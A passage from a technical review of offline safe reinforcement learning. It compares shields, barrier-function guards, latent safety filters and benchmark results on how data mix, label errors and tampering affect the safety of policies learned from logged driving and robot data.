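The method kept the average cost within the limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, as did imitating the truly safe trips. But it issued a certificate on only four tasks, so most of its safe policies were uncertified. Some of the 12 results are also uncertain. On PointCircle1, the mean cost was 17.5, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 17, which extends well past the limit. Many episodes can also exceed the limit even when the average doesn't. Across all 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming put the probability that an episode exceeds its limit at 22% for the method, compared with 63% for imitating everything.

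A certificate on the training data does not bound the policy's cost. If a quarter of the selected trips cost 60 and the rest cost 10, a policy that imitates them perfectly will average 22.5, which exceeds a limit of 20. Imitation errors can raise the cost further. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trips were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was nearly three times the limit. On three tasks, the policy exceeded the limit even when every trip it imitated was safe.

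The certified data can also help other methods. CDT trained on the full data exceeded the limit on all eight Goal and Button tasks at every target cost tested. After retraining on certified selections from the four tasks, two of which are Goal tasks, it stayed within the limit in all 36 runs. When α was loosened to 0.40, it exceeded the limit on every navigation task for at least one selection. Haroon and Fleming explain that plain imitation averages over a few unsafe trips, while CDT aims for high reward and so favors them.

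The benchmark's cost function generated all the comparisons in these experiments, with no human judges. The comparisons also helped less than one might expect, since a classifier trained directly on 200 labels was safe on 11 tasks. The main advantage of learning from comparisons is that it leaves all 200 labels free for the test.

### Shields and the risk they count

Galesloot and colleagues use the log to build a shield, which blocks actions whose risk is too high. They estimate the probability of each possible transition and add a margin of √(ln(2/δ_T)/(2N)) on either side, where N is the number of times the log shows the transition's action taken in its starting state, and δ_T is the error probability allowed for that transition. These intervals form an uncertainty set, which they use to compute each action's worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target,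 assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield blocks the action if this probability reaches a threshold θ.

Suppose the van's model has 1,000 transitions and an overall error probability of 10%, so δ_T is 0.0001. After 100 passes through a bend with hardly any skids, the margin is 0.22, and a shield with θ = 0.2 blocks the manoeuvre. After 10,000 passes the margin is 0.022, and the shield allows it.

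This shield restricts which actions can be chosen while SPIBB computes the policy, so it isn't a separate component at run time. Galesloot and colleagues also apply the shield to the baseline so SPIBB never falls back on a blocked action. In four small simulated problems, each repeated 1,000 times, shielding helped most when data were scarce. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. In a grid with holes in the ice, the smallest datasets produced policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

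The guarantee requires a finite set of states and knowledge of which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. Every state must also have at least one action that meets the threshold. The guarantee applies to each action separately and does not account for risks already taken. If taking a bend fast has a 10% chance of a crash and the van could drive slowly afterwards, a shield with θ = 0.2 allows it at every such bend. Over ten bends taken fast, the chance of a crash is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

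Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a *violation budget*, which starts at the tolerated probability of a violation, p, and which the shield tracks at run time. Before each action, the policy assigns a budget to every possible next state, with 1 for unsafe states, and the worst-case expected budget must not exceed the current one. With p = 0.2, one fast bend leaves a budget of (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.11, and a second leaves 0.012. The van can then take the third bend fast only by a random choice with a probability of about 12%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy obeying the shield keeps the probability of a violation within p in every world in the uncertainty set. If the shield's risk estimates are exact, it also allows every policy that meets this limit.

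The experiments used a simulator to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state–action pair, which a company with only logs can't do. When samples were too few, the intervals around the estimated probabilities were too wide for any shield to exist. Shields that used the estimates without intervals often missed the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes because, for instance, ten samples without a crash give an estimated risk of zero. The guarantee also requires either a known list of possible transitions or a known minimum probability for each one, because intervals alone can't establish that a transition is impossible.

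### Guards for continuous control

A van's steering and speed vary continuously, so a guard can't list every state and action. A *control barrier function* B(x) instead measures how much room remains before danger. It is positive or zero in states from which the controller can stay safe and negative elsewhere. The guard limits how fast B may fall. If the limit is half of B's current value per second, a van with 10 metres to spare may lose 5 metres of margin per second, but a van with 1 metre to spare may lose only half a metre per second. If the proposed action breaks this rule, the guard makes the smallest change that satisfies it.

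Engineers usually need a model of the system to construct B. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) learns B from the log, using nearly the same target as FISOR's hazard critic but with the sign reversed. It fits B only to logged actions, as FISOR does for its critic. It also trains a separate dynamics model, which the guard uses at run time to calculate how an action would change B.

In a simulated vehicle task with one obstacle, a policy that imitated the logged data was safe in 48.9% of episodes. Adding the guard raised this to 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for FISOR without a guard. Replacing the learned dynamics model with the true one raised the guarded policy's rate to 99.5%. When Tayal and colleagues instead used the learned model to train the barrier, only 94.6% of episodes were safe. They attribute this to the model's predictions for actions outside the data.

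The safety proof by Tayal and colleagues requires an exact barrier, exact derivatives, and dynamics in which the effect of a control input is proportional to its size. A learned barrier meets these conditions only approximately, and they state that it isn't a verified certificate. The remaining failure rate of about one episode in 58 would be far too high for a van. They also didn't train the barrier to withstand worst-case disturbances.

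Guards that work from camera images can also fail because their *world model* makes wrong predictions. This model compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code, so the guard can check predicted futures for danger. In one example from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a simulated car drives towards a forbidden area that the training data don't cover. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place on the other side, so the guard doesn't detect the danger.

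The UNISafe filter trains several predictors and measures how much they disagree beyond the randomness each one predicts. It treats any transition with too much disagreement as a failure, just like a collision. It then learns which states lead to either kind of failure and trains a fallback policy to avoid both. At run time, the fallback policy takes over if the predicted outcome of a proposed action looks unsafe.

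To set the disagreement threshold, Seo and colleagues use *conformal prediction* on recorded trajectories held back from training. They summarise each trajectory by a high quantile of its disagreement values. With 99 trajectories and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these summaries. For at least 95% of new trajectories from the same distribution, the filter will then flag no more than a chosen share of steps. This limits false alarms but not the number of dangerous situations the filter misses, because the held-back trajectories contain no unfamiliar situations.

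In simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack without toppling the top one. It failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a filter, in 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and in 20% with UNISafe. With UNISafe, 8% of trials ran out of time, and the filter intervened in 38% of cases, compared with 7% for the simpler filter. A variant that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty cut failures to 18%, but 28% of its trials ran out of time.

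Seo and colleagues do not claim to guarantee that the whole system is safe. Its safety depends on whether the world model is accurate wherever the predictors agree and whether the fallback policy works. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances.

### When the policy and the guard share a blind spot

Critics can object that a guard learned from the same log will fail where the policy fails. If a faulty sensor recorded collisions as clean driving, both will treat those manoeuvres as safe. The guard can also fail when road conditions change. A van doing 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake at 7 m/s², but about 139 metres on ice, where braking might reach only 1 m/s². With a lorry stopped 100 metres ahead, a barrier learned on dry roads would show 80 metres to spare when the van can no longer stop. UNISafe might not help either, because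 its predictors, like DROCO's dynamics models, could all predict the same dry-road distance unless the ice made the camera images unlike those used in training.

Defenders reply that a guard has a simpler task, because it has to recognise danger but not work out which safe action earns the most reward. It may therefore get right what the policy gets wrong. The vehicle experiment supports this, because the imitating policy and the barrier learned from the same log. However, that policy wasn't trained to avoid danger, so a guard had a lot to correct. The gain over FISOR, which already estimates hazards, was only 2.5 percentage points. The result also doesn't answer the objection about ice, because the test vehicle behaved as it had in the log.

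A guard can hand over to a controller that does not depend on the logged data, such as a human driver or a braking system that engineers have tested on ice. SPIBB similarly returns to the baseline policy where data are scarce. This helps only if the known controller is safe, an assumption that Galesloot and colleagues criticise in SPIBB. The controller must also take over in time. If the van needs 139 metres to stop on ice, no brakes can stop it in 100, so the guard would need a warning from outside the log, such as a thermometer reading, to lower the permitted speed in advance.

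Adding a guard also changes the policy that the company has to test. If the guard brakes hard in a situation where only one driver in 100 did, importance sampling multiplies the weight of that driver's trip by 100. If no driver braked hard there, the company can't estimate from the log what happens next and needs a simulator or a test track.

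## How much the make-up of the data decides safety

Researchers who rely on staying close to the data expect a good algorithm to pick out the safe behaviour in a log that also contains unsafe behaviour. Those who prefer to change the data expect the mix of trips in the log to determine most of the outcome, whichever algorithm is used. Their predictions differ for a good algorithm trained on a tempting log and for a simple algorithm trained on a well-chosen one.

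### Seven methods on the same logs

DSRL's main experiment provides evidence on both cases. Liu and colleagues trained seven methods on each of the 38 logs. Two of the methods only imitate and have no critic. One copies every trip, and the other copies only the trips that meet the cost limit. Each cell in the table gives the average normalised reward, then the average normalised cost. The last column gives the number of tasks on which a method's average cost was below the limit.

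| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks within the limit, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all trips | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |
| Imitating safe trips | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 |
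| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 |

Other papers may quote different Safety-Gymnasium averages from the 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues: 2.30 for imitating all trips, 0.60 for imitating safe trips, 1.01 for CDT, 2.88 for BCQ-Lag and 3.15 for CPQ. Those averages cover only 15 of the journal version's 21 tasks. Results on those 15 are the same in both versions, but most methods did badly on the six tasks added in the journal version.

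The first two rows are the best evidence that the make-up of the data determines safety. They use the same learner and differ only in the choice of trips, but the number of tasks within the limit rises from 7 to 31. BCQ-Lag, which has a cost critic and a multiplier but learns from the whole log, stays within the limit on 8. Haroon and Fleming later found the same pattern. In their tests, imitation met the limit on 2 of 15 tasks when it copied every trip and on 12 when it copied only the truly safe ones.

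However, choosing the safe trips requires a correct cost label for every trip, so the filter is itself a simple algorithm that uses the same information as the others. Imitating only safe trips also doesn't guarantee a safe policy. It produced a cost of 3.38 times the limit on one task in which a simulated car drives around a circle, and 3.25 times the limit on one of the driving tasks. An imitator makes mistakes, and a log of safe trips may not include examples of how to recover from them.

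The algorithm made more difference to reward. CDT and the algorithm that imitates only safe trips both met the limit on 18 tasks, and CDT earned more reward on 15 of them. CDT also learns from unsafe trips, which often contain better driving than the safe ones.

CPQ can do very badly on logs that other methods handle tolerably. On two tasks in which a simulated car has to reach the right button, its normalised costs were 9.66 and 12.51, while CDT's were 1.60 and 1.58 on the same logs. On the nine driving tasks, CPQ's cost never rose above 0.08, but its reward was below zero, meaning it earned less than the worst trip in the log. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to the cost critic, which can estimate costs too high or too low.

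### Does the share of safe trips predict the outcome?

If the mix decides, methods should do worse on logs with fewer safe trips. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, counted the safe trips in every DSRL log, using a cost limit of 20, 40 or 80 depending on the task. Six of the Safety-Gymnasium logs are less than 30% safe, and four are more than 50% safe. Setting these counts beside the 2024 results gives the following numbers of tasks within the limit:

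| Method | Logs under 30% safe | Logs over 50% safe |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all trips | 0 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| CPQ | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Imitating safe trips | 3 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| CDT | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 |

The share of safe trips predicts the results of plain imitation very well, and those of BCQ-Lag just as well. This fits the objection that BCQ-Lag inherits the faults of the behaviour it stays close to. But CDT did better on the logs with fewer safe trips. There are few logs, and their tasks differ in other ways. The six logs come from circle and speed-limit tasks, while the four come from tasks about reaching goals or pushing objects. Liu and colleagues report that CDT does poorly where outcomes are highly random, which may affect its results more than the share of safe trips does.

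The driving logs are also an exception. Between 52% and 87% of their trips are safe, but imitating all of them exceeded the limit on all nine tasks. One possible reason is that the share of safe trips doesn't reflect how unsafe the others are. If 87% of trips had a cost of 0 and the other 13% had a cost of 400 each, the average would be 52, well over a limit of 20. Copying errors could also cause crashes that the original controllers avoided. The published averages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

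The share of high-reward trajectories that are safe may be a better measure of how strongly a dataset steers a reward-seeking algorithm toward unsafe behavior. Seo and colleagues count a trajectory as high-reward if its reward is higher than that of 90% of the safe trajectories. Only 3% of the high-reward trajectories are safe on one circle task, compared with 52% on a task in which a car runs under a speed limit.

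The data mix doesn't fully explain the results on a task either. Liu and colleagues point out that many methods fail on the circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium but stay within the limit on nearly identical ones in Bullet-Safety-Gym. They suggest that this is because Safety-Gymnasium has longer episodes and shorter time steps. But the share of safe trips also differs, at 19–39% in Safety-Gymnasium and 28–44% in Bullet-Safety-Gym, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

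### Fewer trips, or a worse mix

DSRL's filters change the logged data while keeping the task the same. This allows a more direct test of how the make-up of the data affects safety than comparing different tasks, which can only suggest an answer.

Liu and colleagues used the density filter to train the methods on smaller and smaller parts of each log. Costs generally rose as the data became sparser. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were noticeably sensitive to the amount of data, while CDT held up well. The same loss of data harmed some methods much more than others, which is evidence that the algorithm matters.

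The discarding filter changed the mix of trajectories in the data. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, tempting datasets, which contain high-reward, high-cost trajectories, usually led to policies with high reward and high cost. Datasets without those trajectories tended to produce safer policies. This pattern held across most of the methods and is in the direction the second view predicts.

Neither test separates the *share* of safe trips from their *number*. Suppose the delivery company has 1,000 trips, of which 400 are safe. Keeping a random tenth leaves 40 safe trips out of 100, which cuts the number by 90% but keeps the share at 40%. Deleting 360 of the safe trips also leaves 40, but out of 640, so the share falls to about 6%. A method that needs a certain number of safe examples would be harmed equally in both cases, while one that copies the typical driver would be harmed mainly in the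 second. DSRL's tempting filter also makes the log smaller, so a rise in cost could come from the worse mix or from the missing data.

The make-up of a log also depends on the cost limit. If κ falls from 40 to 10, any trip with a cost of 25 changes from a safe example to an unsafe one, even though the data is the same. Liu and colleagues note that their stricter limits are harder because they leave few safe trips and many tempting unsafe ones. Averaging over three limits therefore in effect combines results from three different logs into one score.

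### One algorithm on reshaped data

OASIS, which generates driving data to specification, gives the second view its strongest experimental support. Yao and colleagues trained BCQ-Lag on tempting logs from six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, with a cost limit of 20 and three training runs per task. They then trained the same algorithm on data that OASIS had generated from those logs and, as a control, on data from a CVAE, a simpler generator. Each cell in the table gives reward, then cost. The last column shows FISOR, which learned from the original tempting logs.

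| Task | BCQ-Lag, original log | BCQ-Lag, CVAE data | BCQ-Lag, OASIS data | FISOR, original log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.25 / 1.40 | 0.28 / 0.79 | 0.17 / 0.04 |
| CarRun | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.88 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.02 | 0.85 / 0.15 |
| DroneRun | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.21 / 2.80 | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.44 / 2.52 |
| BallCircle | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.49 / 1.39 | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.28 / 0.00 |
| CarCircle | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.60 / 1.77 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.24 / 0.15 |
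| DroneCircle | 0.88 / 3.90 | 0.01 / 3.31 | 0.60 / 0.25 | 0.49 / 0.02 |

On the original logs, BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on all six tasks, with costs 1.96 to 5.19 times the limit. On the OASIS data, its average cost was within the limit on all six, but on the CVAE data it met the limit on only one. Yao and colleagues examined the two generators on CarCircle and found that the CVAE produced almost the same driving whatever reward and cost they requested, while OASIS changed the driving as requested. The improvement therefore appears to come from the changed mix of data, since generating new data isn't enough by itself.

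FISOR's results complicate this conclusion. It learned from the same tempting logs without any reshaping and stayed within the limit on five of the six tasks, so an algorithm can produce safe policies even from poor data. But its conservative behavior reduced its reward, which on the two circle tasks with the ball and the car was less than half of what BCQ-Lag earned on the OASIS data. FISOR is designed to avoid unsafe states entirely, a stricter goal than an average cost of 20, so some of the lost reward reflects that goal rather than a failure to learn.

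Yao and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that only OASIS learns policies that are both safe and rewarding. CDT, COptiDICE and BCQ-Lag with CVAE data all met the safety limit on CarRun and earned more reward than OASIS, with CDT reaching 0.96. On DroneRun, OASIS was the only method within the limit, but its reward was just 0.13.

Some OASIS runs also exceeded the cost limit, even though the averages were below it. Over three runs, the cost averaged 0.79 on DroneRun and 0.89 on CarCircle, with standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.59. Spreads that wide are possible only if at least one run on each task exceeded the limit. The same probably happened on BallRun, where the standard deviation was 0.37. The results are also sensitive to settings. Doubling the number of denoising steps from 20 to 40 raised the cost on BallCircle from 0.45 to 0.99.

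The reweighting test succeeded on a complete log and failed on a tempting one. This suggests that an algorithm can correct the proportions in a log if the log contains the necessary examples, and that the failure occurs because those examples are missing.

In the other test, Yao and colleagues varied the amount of generated data on BallCircle. BCQ-Lag still learned a good policy from a generated set less than 2% as large as the original log, equivalent to at most about 18 of the log's 886 trips. A few good examples apparently helped more than hundreds of poor ones. But the generator had learned from the original log, so the test doesn't show that recording only 18 trips would be enough.

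Yao and colleagues also tried complete logs, conservative logs and logs with few trips of medium reward and cost. They report that most methods other than OASIS still failed to find a safe policy, and that OASIS had the highest reward among the methods that did. They used different cost limits for different kinds of log, so differences in results between kinds may come partly from the limits.

### Varying the safe and the rewarding examples separately

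In most logs, reward and danger rise together because the fastest trips tend to be the most dangerous. DexDICE separates the two by using a small set of safe trips, which may be slow, and a small set of high-reward trips, which may be dangerous. Someone has to pick out both sets beforehand, and the rest of the log has no reward or cost labels.

DexDICE considers only policies whose actions are all supported by the safe trips, and looks for the one whose behaviour is closest to the high-reward trips. It trains a classifier to distinguish the safe trips from the log as a whole and sets the cut-off so that less than 1% of the recorded safe actions fall below it. This constraint limits which actions the policy may take but not how often, so, unlike a limit on KL divergence, it doesn't penalise a safe action for being rare.

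Seo and colleagues tested DexDICE on all 38 DSRL tasks with ten safe trips and ten high-reward trips, and gave the other methods the same information. CDT, TraC (another offline safe method) and a version of FISOR need reward or cost labels, so they received estimates derived from the two sets. They also tested two versions of DemoDICE, an older imitation method that tries to match how often each set of trips shows an action. One version uses the whole log and the other uses only the safe trips.

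| Method | Tasks within the limit, out of 38 | Mean reward: Safety-Gymnasium / Bullet / MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the high-reward trips | 5 | 0.46 / 0.57 / 0.76 |
| FISOR, estimated costs | 4 | 0.58 / 0.60 / 0.62 |
| DemoDICE, whole log | 12 | 0.47 / 0.63 / 0.71 |
| CDT, estimated labels | 20 | 0.43 / 0.44 / 0.23 |
| TraC, estimated labels | 29 | 0.19 / 0.35 / 0.23 |
| DemoDICE, safe trips only | 32 | 0.27 / 0.46 / 0.33 |
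| DexDICE | 31 | 0.37 / 0.59 / 0.50 |

With the same 20 labelled trips and the same log, the number of tasks within the limit ranged from 4 to 32 depending on the algorithm, so the choice of algorithm matters a great deal. The data matters too. The two versions of DemoDICE differ mainly in the data they draw on, and the cautious version stayed within the limit on 32 tasks, compared with 12 for the other, but earned between a quarter and a half less reward. DexDICE was about as safe as the cautious version and kept much more of the reward.

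FISOR scored low here but did well on tempting logs in the OASIS tests. The main difference is that it had true cost labels in those tests and only estimated ones here. A method that can learn safe behavior from a poor mix of data may be especially dependent on accurate labels.

Seo and colleagues set the exact mix of examples in each dataset by training four kinds of controller for each of six circle and speed-limit tasks: safe with high reward, safe with medium reward, unsafe with high reward and unsafe with medium reward. In one series, they varied the number of safe trips from 2 to 20 while keeping ten high-reward trips, and then did the reverse. DexDICE stayed safe except when there were only two safe trips, which were too few to establish which actions were safe.

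In another series of tests, both sets had 20 trips, but the proportion of trips that were both safe and high-reward varied. The other methods deteriorated sharply as this proportion fell. DexDICE kept its safety and reward when 25% of the high-reward set (five trips) was safe, but failed to do so at 5% (one trip). The better algorithm therefore tolerated poorer data, but still failed when the data was poor enough.

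Of the existing experiments, these come closest to a fair comparison between the effect of the data's make-up and the effect of the algorithm, but they vary only the labelled examples. The unlabelled log always contained all four kinds of driving, so the experiments can't show what happens when nobody drove both safely and well, which was the situation where reweighting failed.

DexDICE also has a theorem guaranteeing that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an ideal policy never enters the unsafe region. One condition is that the share of safe actions rejected by the cut-off exceeds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of independent safe examples. For δ = 0.1 and the 1% setting used in the experiments, n must be at least about 15,000. Ten trips of 1,000 steps supply only 10,000 examples, and successive steps of one trip are far from independent. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the policy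 they train can take actions outside the safe set, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

In a test of DexDICE outside simulation, one person steered a wheeled robot past two obstacles 114 times, with ten deliberately aggressive runs and ten deliberately cautious ones. The DexDICE policy then reached the goal in all ten trials and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy that imitated only safe runs reached the goal in eight trials, took more than twice as long, and was too close to an obstacle 3.8% of the time. Safe data again did not produce a safe policy. But ten trials without a failure are weak evidence of a low failure rate, since a policy that fails one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

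### How many unsafe examples a learner needs

The best mix of safe and unsafe trips depends on the algorithm, so deleting all the unsafe ones may not always help. FISOR's failures in the PROCO tests came from logs without violations, which suggests that a method with a critic may need unsafe trips that an imitator is better off without.

In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) measured how the number of unsafe examples affects safety. Their method takes a few trips marked as bad and many unmarked high-reward trips with all levels of cost. It learns a cost function that scores the marked trips higher than the unmarked ones, then imitates the unmarked trips while avoiding actions with a high estimated cost. A company might have similar data, because collisions and traffic fines identify bad trips without anyone labelling every time step.

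On a circle task, Burnwal and colleagues varied the number of marked trips between 5, 10, 20 and 50. Every method became less safe as the number fell, because a smaller set covers fewer kinds of bad driving. Here, too, the ranking of the methods stayed the same, with OSIL the safest at every size. That result comes from a single task, and OSIL always had plenty of high-reward trips to imitate. Its developers name its reliance on such trips as its main limitation.

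An earlier method from the same team shows how the mix can enter an algorithm's guarantee. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, compare groups of K trips instead of single trips. A group drawn from the marked trips should cost more than a group drawn from the unmarked ones, provided that the unmarked group contains at least one safe trip. If a share α of the unmarked trips is safe, the probability of this is

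1 − (1 − α)ᴷ.

With 20% safe trips, groups of 14 contain a safe one more than 95% of the time. With 1% safe trips, reaching that probability takes groups of 299. The algorithm can compensate for a poor mix by comparing more trips at a time, at least under the theorem's assumption that all the bad trips have about the same cost. If the data contain no safe trips (α = 0), no group size K helps.

### Testing the algorithm and the mix together

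None of these experiments tests a full range of algorithms on a full range of data mixes while keeping the amount of data fixed. Such a test would be needed to settle how much the algorithm and the data mix each contribute to safety.

Researchers could do this with controllers of the four kinds that Seo and colleagues trained. For each task, they could compose four mixes, in which 10% or 50% of the trips are safe and either none or a fifth of the safe trips earn high reward. Building each mix with 100 trips and again with 1,000 would give eight logs, and comparing logs of the same size would separate the effect of the mix from that of the amount of data. A ninth log without any unsafe trips would test whether methods with a cost critic need violations in their training data.

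Six methods, nine logs and five training runs for each combination would require 270 policies per task, or 1,620 for six tasks. Liu and colleagues trained more than 2,000 for their main comparison, so an experiment of this size is feasible. The cost limit and the labels would have to stay the same across all runs, and each method would need the same amount of tuning. In DSRL, Liu and colleagues tuned the safety settings at a cost limit of 40 but tested most of the policies at other limits, which may have favoured methods whose settings transfer well.

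The most informative comparison would be between logs with a few safe, high-reward trips and logs with none. The evidence so far suggests that algorithms such as DexDICE and FISOR can find safe behaviour when it is rare. There is much less reason to expect safe, high-reward behaviour from a log with no example of it, unless the algorithm can join safe stretches of different trips. If the full test confirmed this, the delivery company would do better to pay careful drivers for a few dozen good trips than to keep trying new algorithms on the old log.

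## Whether policies stay safe when labels are wrong or tampered with

Rewarding safe, successful trajectories helps only if the labels in the dataset distinguish them from unsafe ones. Li and colleagues found that pessimistic methods can behave well, and keep a robot upright, even when every reward label is wrong. But when Liu and colleagues falsified the labels of at most a tenth of the high-cost trajectories in DSRL's tests, several methods deteriorated drastically. Most of the apparent conflict between these results is explained by whether the rewards or the costs are wrong, and whether the errors are scattered or concentrated.

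### Wrong rewards and wrong costs

Li and colleagues changed only the rewards. Their algorithms had no cost limit and received no safety labels. The robots stayed upright because of which trips were in the log, and a log that also contains reckless trips needs correct cost labels. With those labels, the van can still meet its cost limit when the rewards are wrong, though it may drive badly, but even perfect rewards won't keep it safe if the cost labels are wrong.

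The direction of the error matters too, because missed dangers usually do more harm than false alarms. Burnwal and colleagues report that their method OSIL, which learns from trips marked as bad, is robust to false alarms, where some of the marked trips were not really high-cost. OSIL may also handle missed dangers fairly well, because an unmarked bad trip is grouped with the other unmarked trips, which the method never assumes to be safe. Most other methods assume that a recorded cost of zero is correct.

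### DSRL's falsified trips

Liu and colleagues describe the trips relabeled by DSRL's noise filter as "lucky", meaning that poor driving happened to produce a good record. They trained each method on logs with 0%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the high-cost trips altered, and averaged the results separately for the Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

CPQ is the only method named among those that deteriorated drastically. On Safety-Gymnasium, its reward fell substantially and its cost rose. But its cost already averaged about three times the limit on these tasks with correct labels, so the result doesn't show a safe method becoming unsafe. The filter also changes reward and cost together, so we can't tell from this experiment which change caused the decline.

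Such trips are still likely to do the most harm to methods that seek the highest reward within the limit. Suppose 400 of the company's 1,000 trips are safe, with an average cost of 5, and the other 600 are reckless, with a cost of 60 each. Only 20 of the safe trips are fast, with a cost of 15 each. A fault then records some of the reckless trips as fast and safe. The table gives the true average cost of two policies under a limit of 20. One imitates every trip labelled safe, and the other imitates only those labelled both safe and fast.

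| Reckless trips recorded as fast and clean | Imitating all "safe" trips | Imitating "safe" and fast trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 |
| 6 (1%) | 6 | 25 |
| 60 (10%) | 12 | 49 |

The hundreds of slow, safe trips dilute the effect of the false records on the plain imitator. The reward-seeking policy gives no weight to those trips, so six false records are enough to push it over the limit.

CPQ's cut-off at the cost limit probably makes this worse, because a modest error in the estimated cost can change the value of a dangerous action from zero to its full reward, which the filter has also inflated.

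### Scattered and concentrated errors

A cost critic that averages over many examples can tolerate scattered errors. If a manoeuvre has a true cost of 60 and a fault records a random 10% of cases as zero, the average recorded cost is 54, still far above the limit of 20. The fault would have to affect two-thirds of cases to bring the average down to the limit.

Rare manoeuvres are more vulnerable to false labels. If the log contains only three cases of a manoeuvre, two false labels bring the average down to 20. With a random error rate of 10%, this happens to about 3% of manoeuvres with three cases. If the log contains 100 such manoeuvres, there is a 94% chance that at least one passes as safe, and an algorithm searching for reward will tend to find it.

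Someone who can choose which labels to change needs to change only those two. But errors can also be concentrated by accident, and these affect the learner much more like tampering than random noise. For example, a sensor that misses every collision on the left side of the van will mislabel the same manoeuvres each time, and recording more trips won't help because the new labels will have the same fault.

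Human judges' errors are probably also concentrated in certain situations. For instance, they may overlook tailgating whenever the video hides the distance to the car ahead. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) proposes using people's judgements of whether behaviour is safe instead of the true costs that offline datasets usually include for every time step. It notes that in many real tasks it is hard to write a cost function that reflects what people value. Haroon and Fleming's certificate depends on such judgements being correct. If judges missed one unsafe trip in five, a selection certified as at most 25% unsafe could be about 31% unsafe.

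### Limiting the influence of tampered records

Outsiders who contribute to a log can tamper with it by submitting false labels or presenting dangerous driving as good. A *certified defence* bounds the effect of any tampering up to a given size.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first practical certificates of this kind for offline reinforcement learning. A fixed rule assigns each trip to one of, say, 50 groups, using only the contents of that trip. The method trains a separate policy on each group, and the 50 policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one trip changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote. A vote that switches from the winning action to the runner-up reduces the winner's lead by two. A lead of more than 2K votes therefore guarantees that the same action wins after K trips are added or removed.

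Suppose 35 policies vote to brake for a pedestrian and 11 vote to keep going. The gap is 24, so the van will still brake if any 11 trips are added to or removed from the training data. Replacing a trip counts as two changes, so the guarantee covers five replacements. When the vote is close, COPA can also add up the votes from the last few time steps, which helps when the right action rarely changes.

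This protection leaves each policy with less training data. If 1,000 trips are split into 50 groups, each policy learns from about 20, and in DSRL's tests costs generally rose as data became sparser. COPA also requires a finite list of actions. To bound total reward, it searches every course an episode could take under tampering, which works only if the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

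Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove both restrictions by randomising the training. They add noise to each update, using techniques from *differential privacy*, which was developed to stop a published result from revealing any one person's data. The noise ensures that changing up to r records multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and b, and J is the expected reward, it follows that

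J(tampered) ≥ e^(−ε) × (J(clean) − bδ).

With ε = 0.69 and a negligible δ, the policy keeps at least half its reward. Allowing for more altered records increases ε and weakens the bound.

On the Atari game Freeway, Liu, Cullen and colleagues guarantee that average reward drops by at most 50% when up to 7.17% of the training trajectories are altered. They report 0.008% for COPA. On Breakout, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%. These comparisons exaggerate the progress. Their Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so COPA's figure can't be a count from the same dataset. COPA's bound also applies to the reward in particular episodes, while the newer bound applies to the average reward.

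The certificates for single actions allow a fairer comparison, because there the two methods earn similar rewards with the same learning algorithm (DQN). The average number of altered trajectories an action could withstand rose from 10.1 to 58.7 on Freeway, but only from 6.6 to 7.6 on Breakout.

The noise also lowers reward when nobody has tampered with anything. At the highest noise level on Breakout, DQN's average score fell from 385 to 268, and C51, another algorithm, fell from 389 to 103. Estimating J(clean) required running 500 episodes in the game, which a company with only its logs can't do.

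More importantly for safety, all these certificates cover only reward or the stability of actions, not a cost limit. A van could keep 90% of its reward after tampering and still speed on every trip. A guarantee that an action won't change is useful if the action is braking for a pedestrian, but the same guarantee can apply to a policy that would have hit the pedestrian without any tampering.

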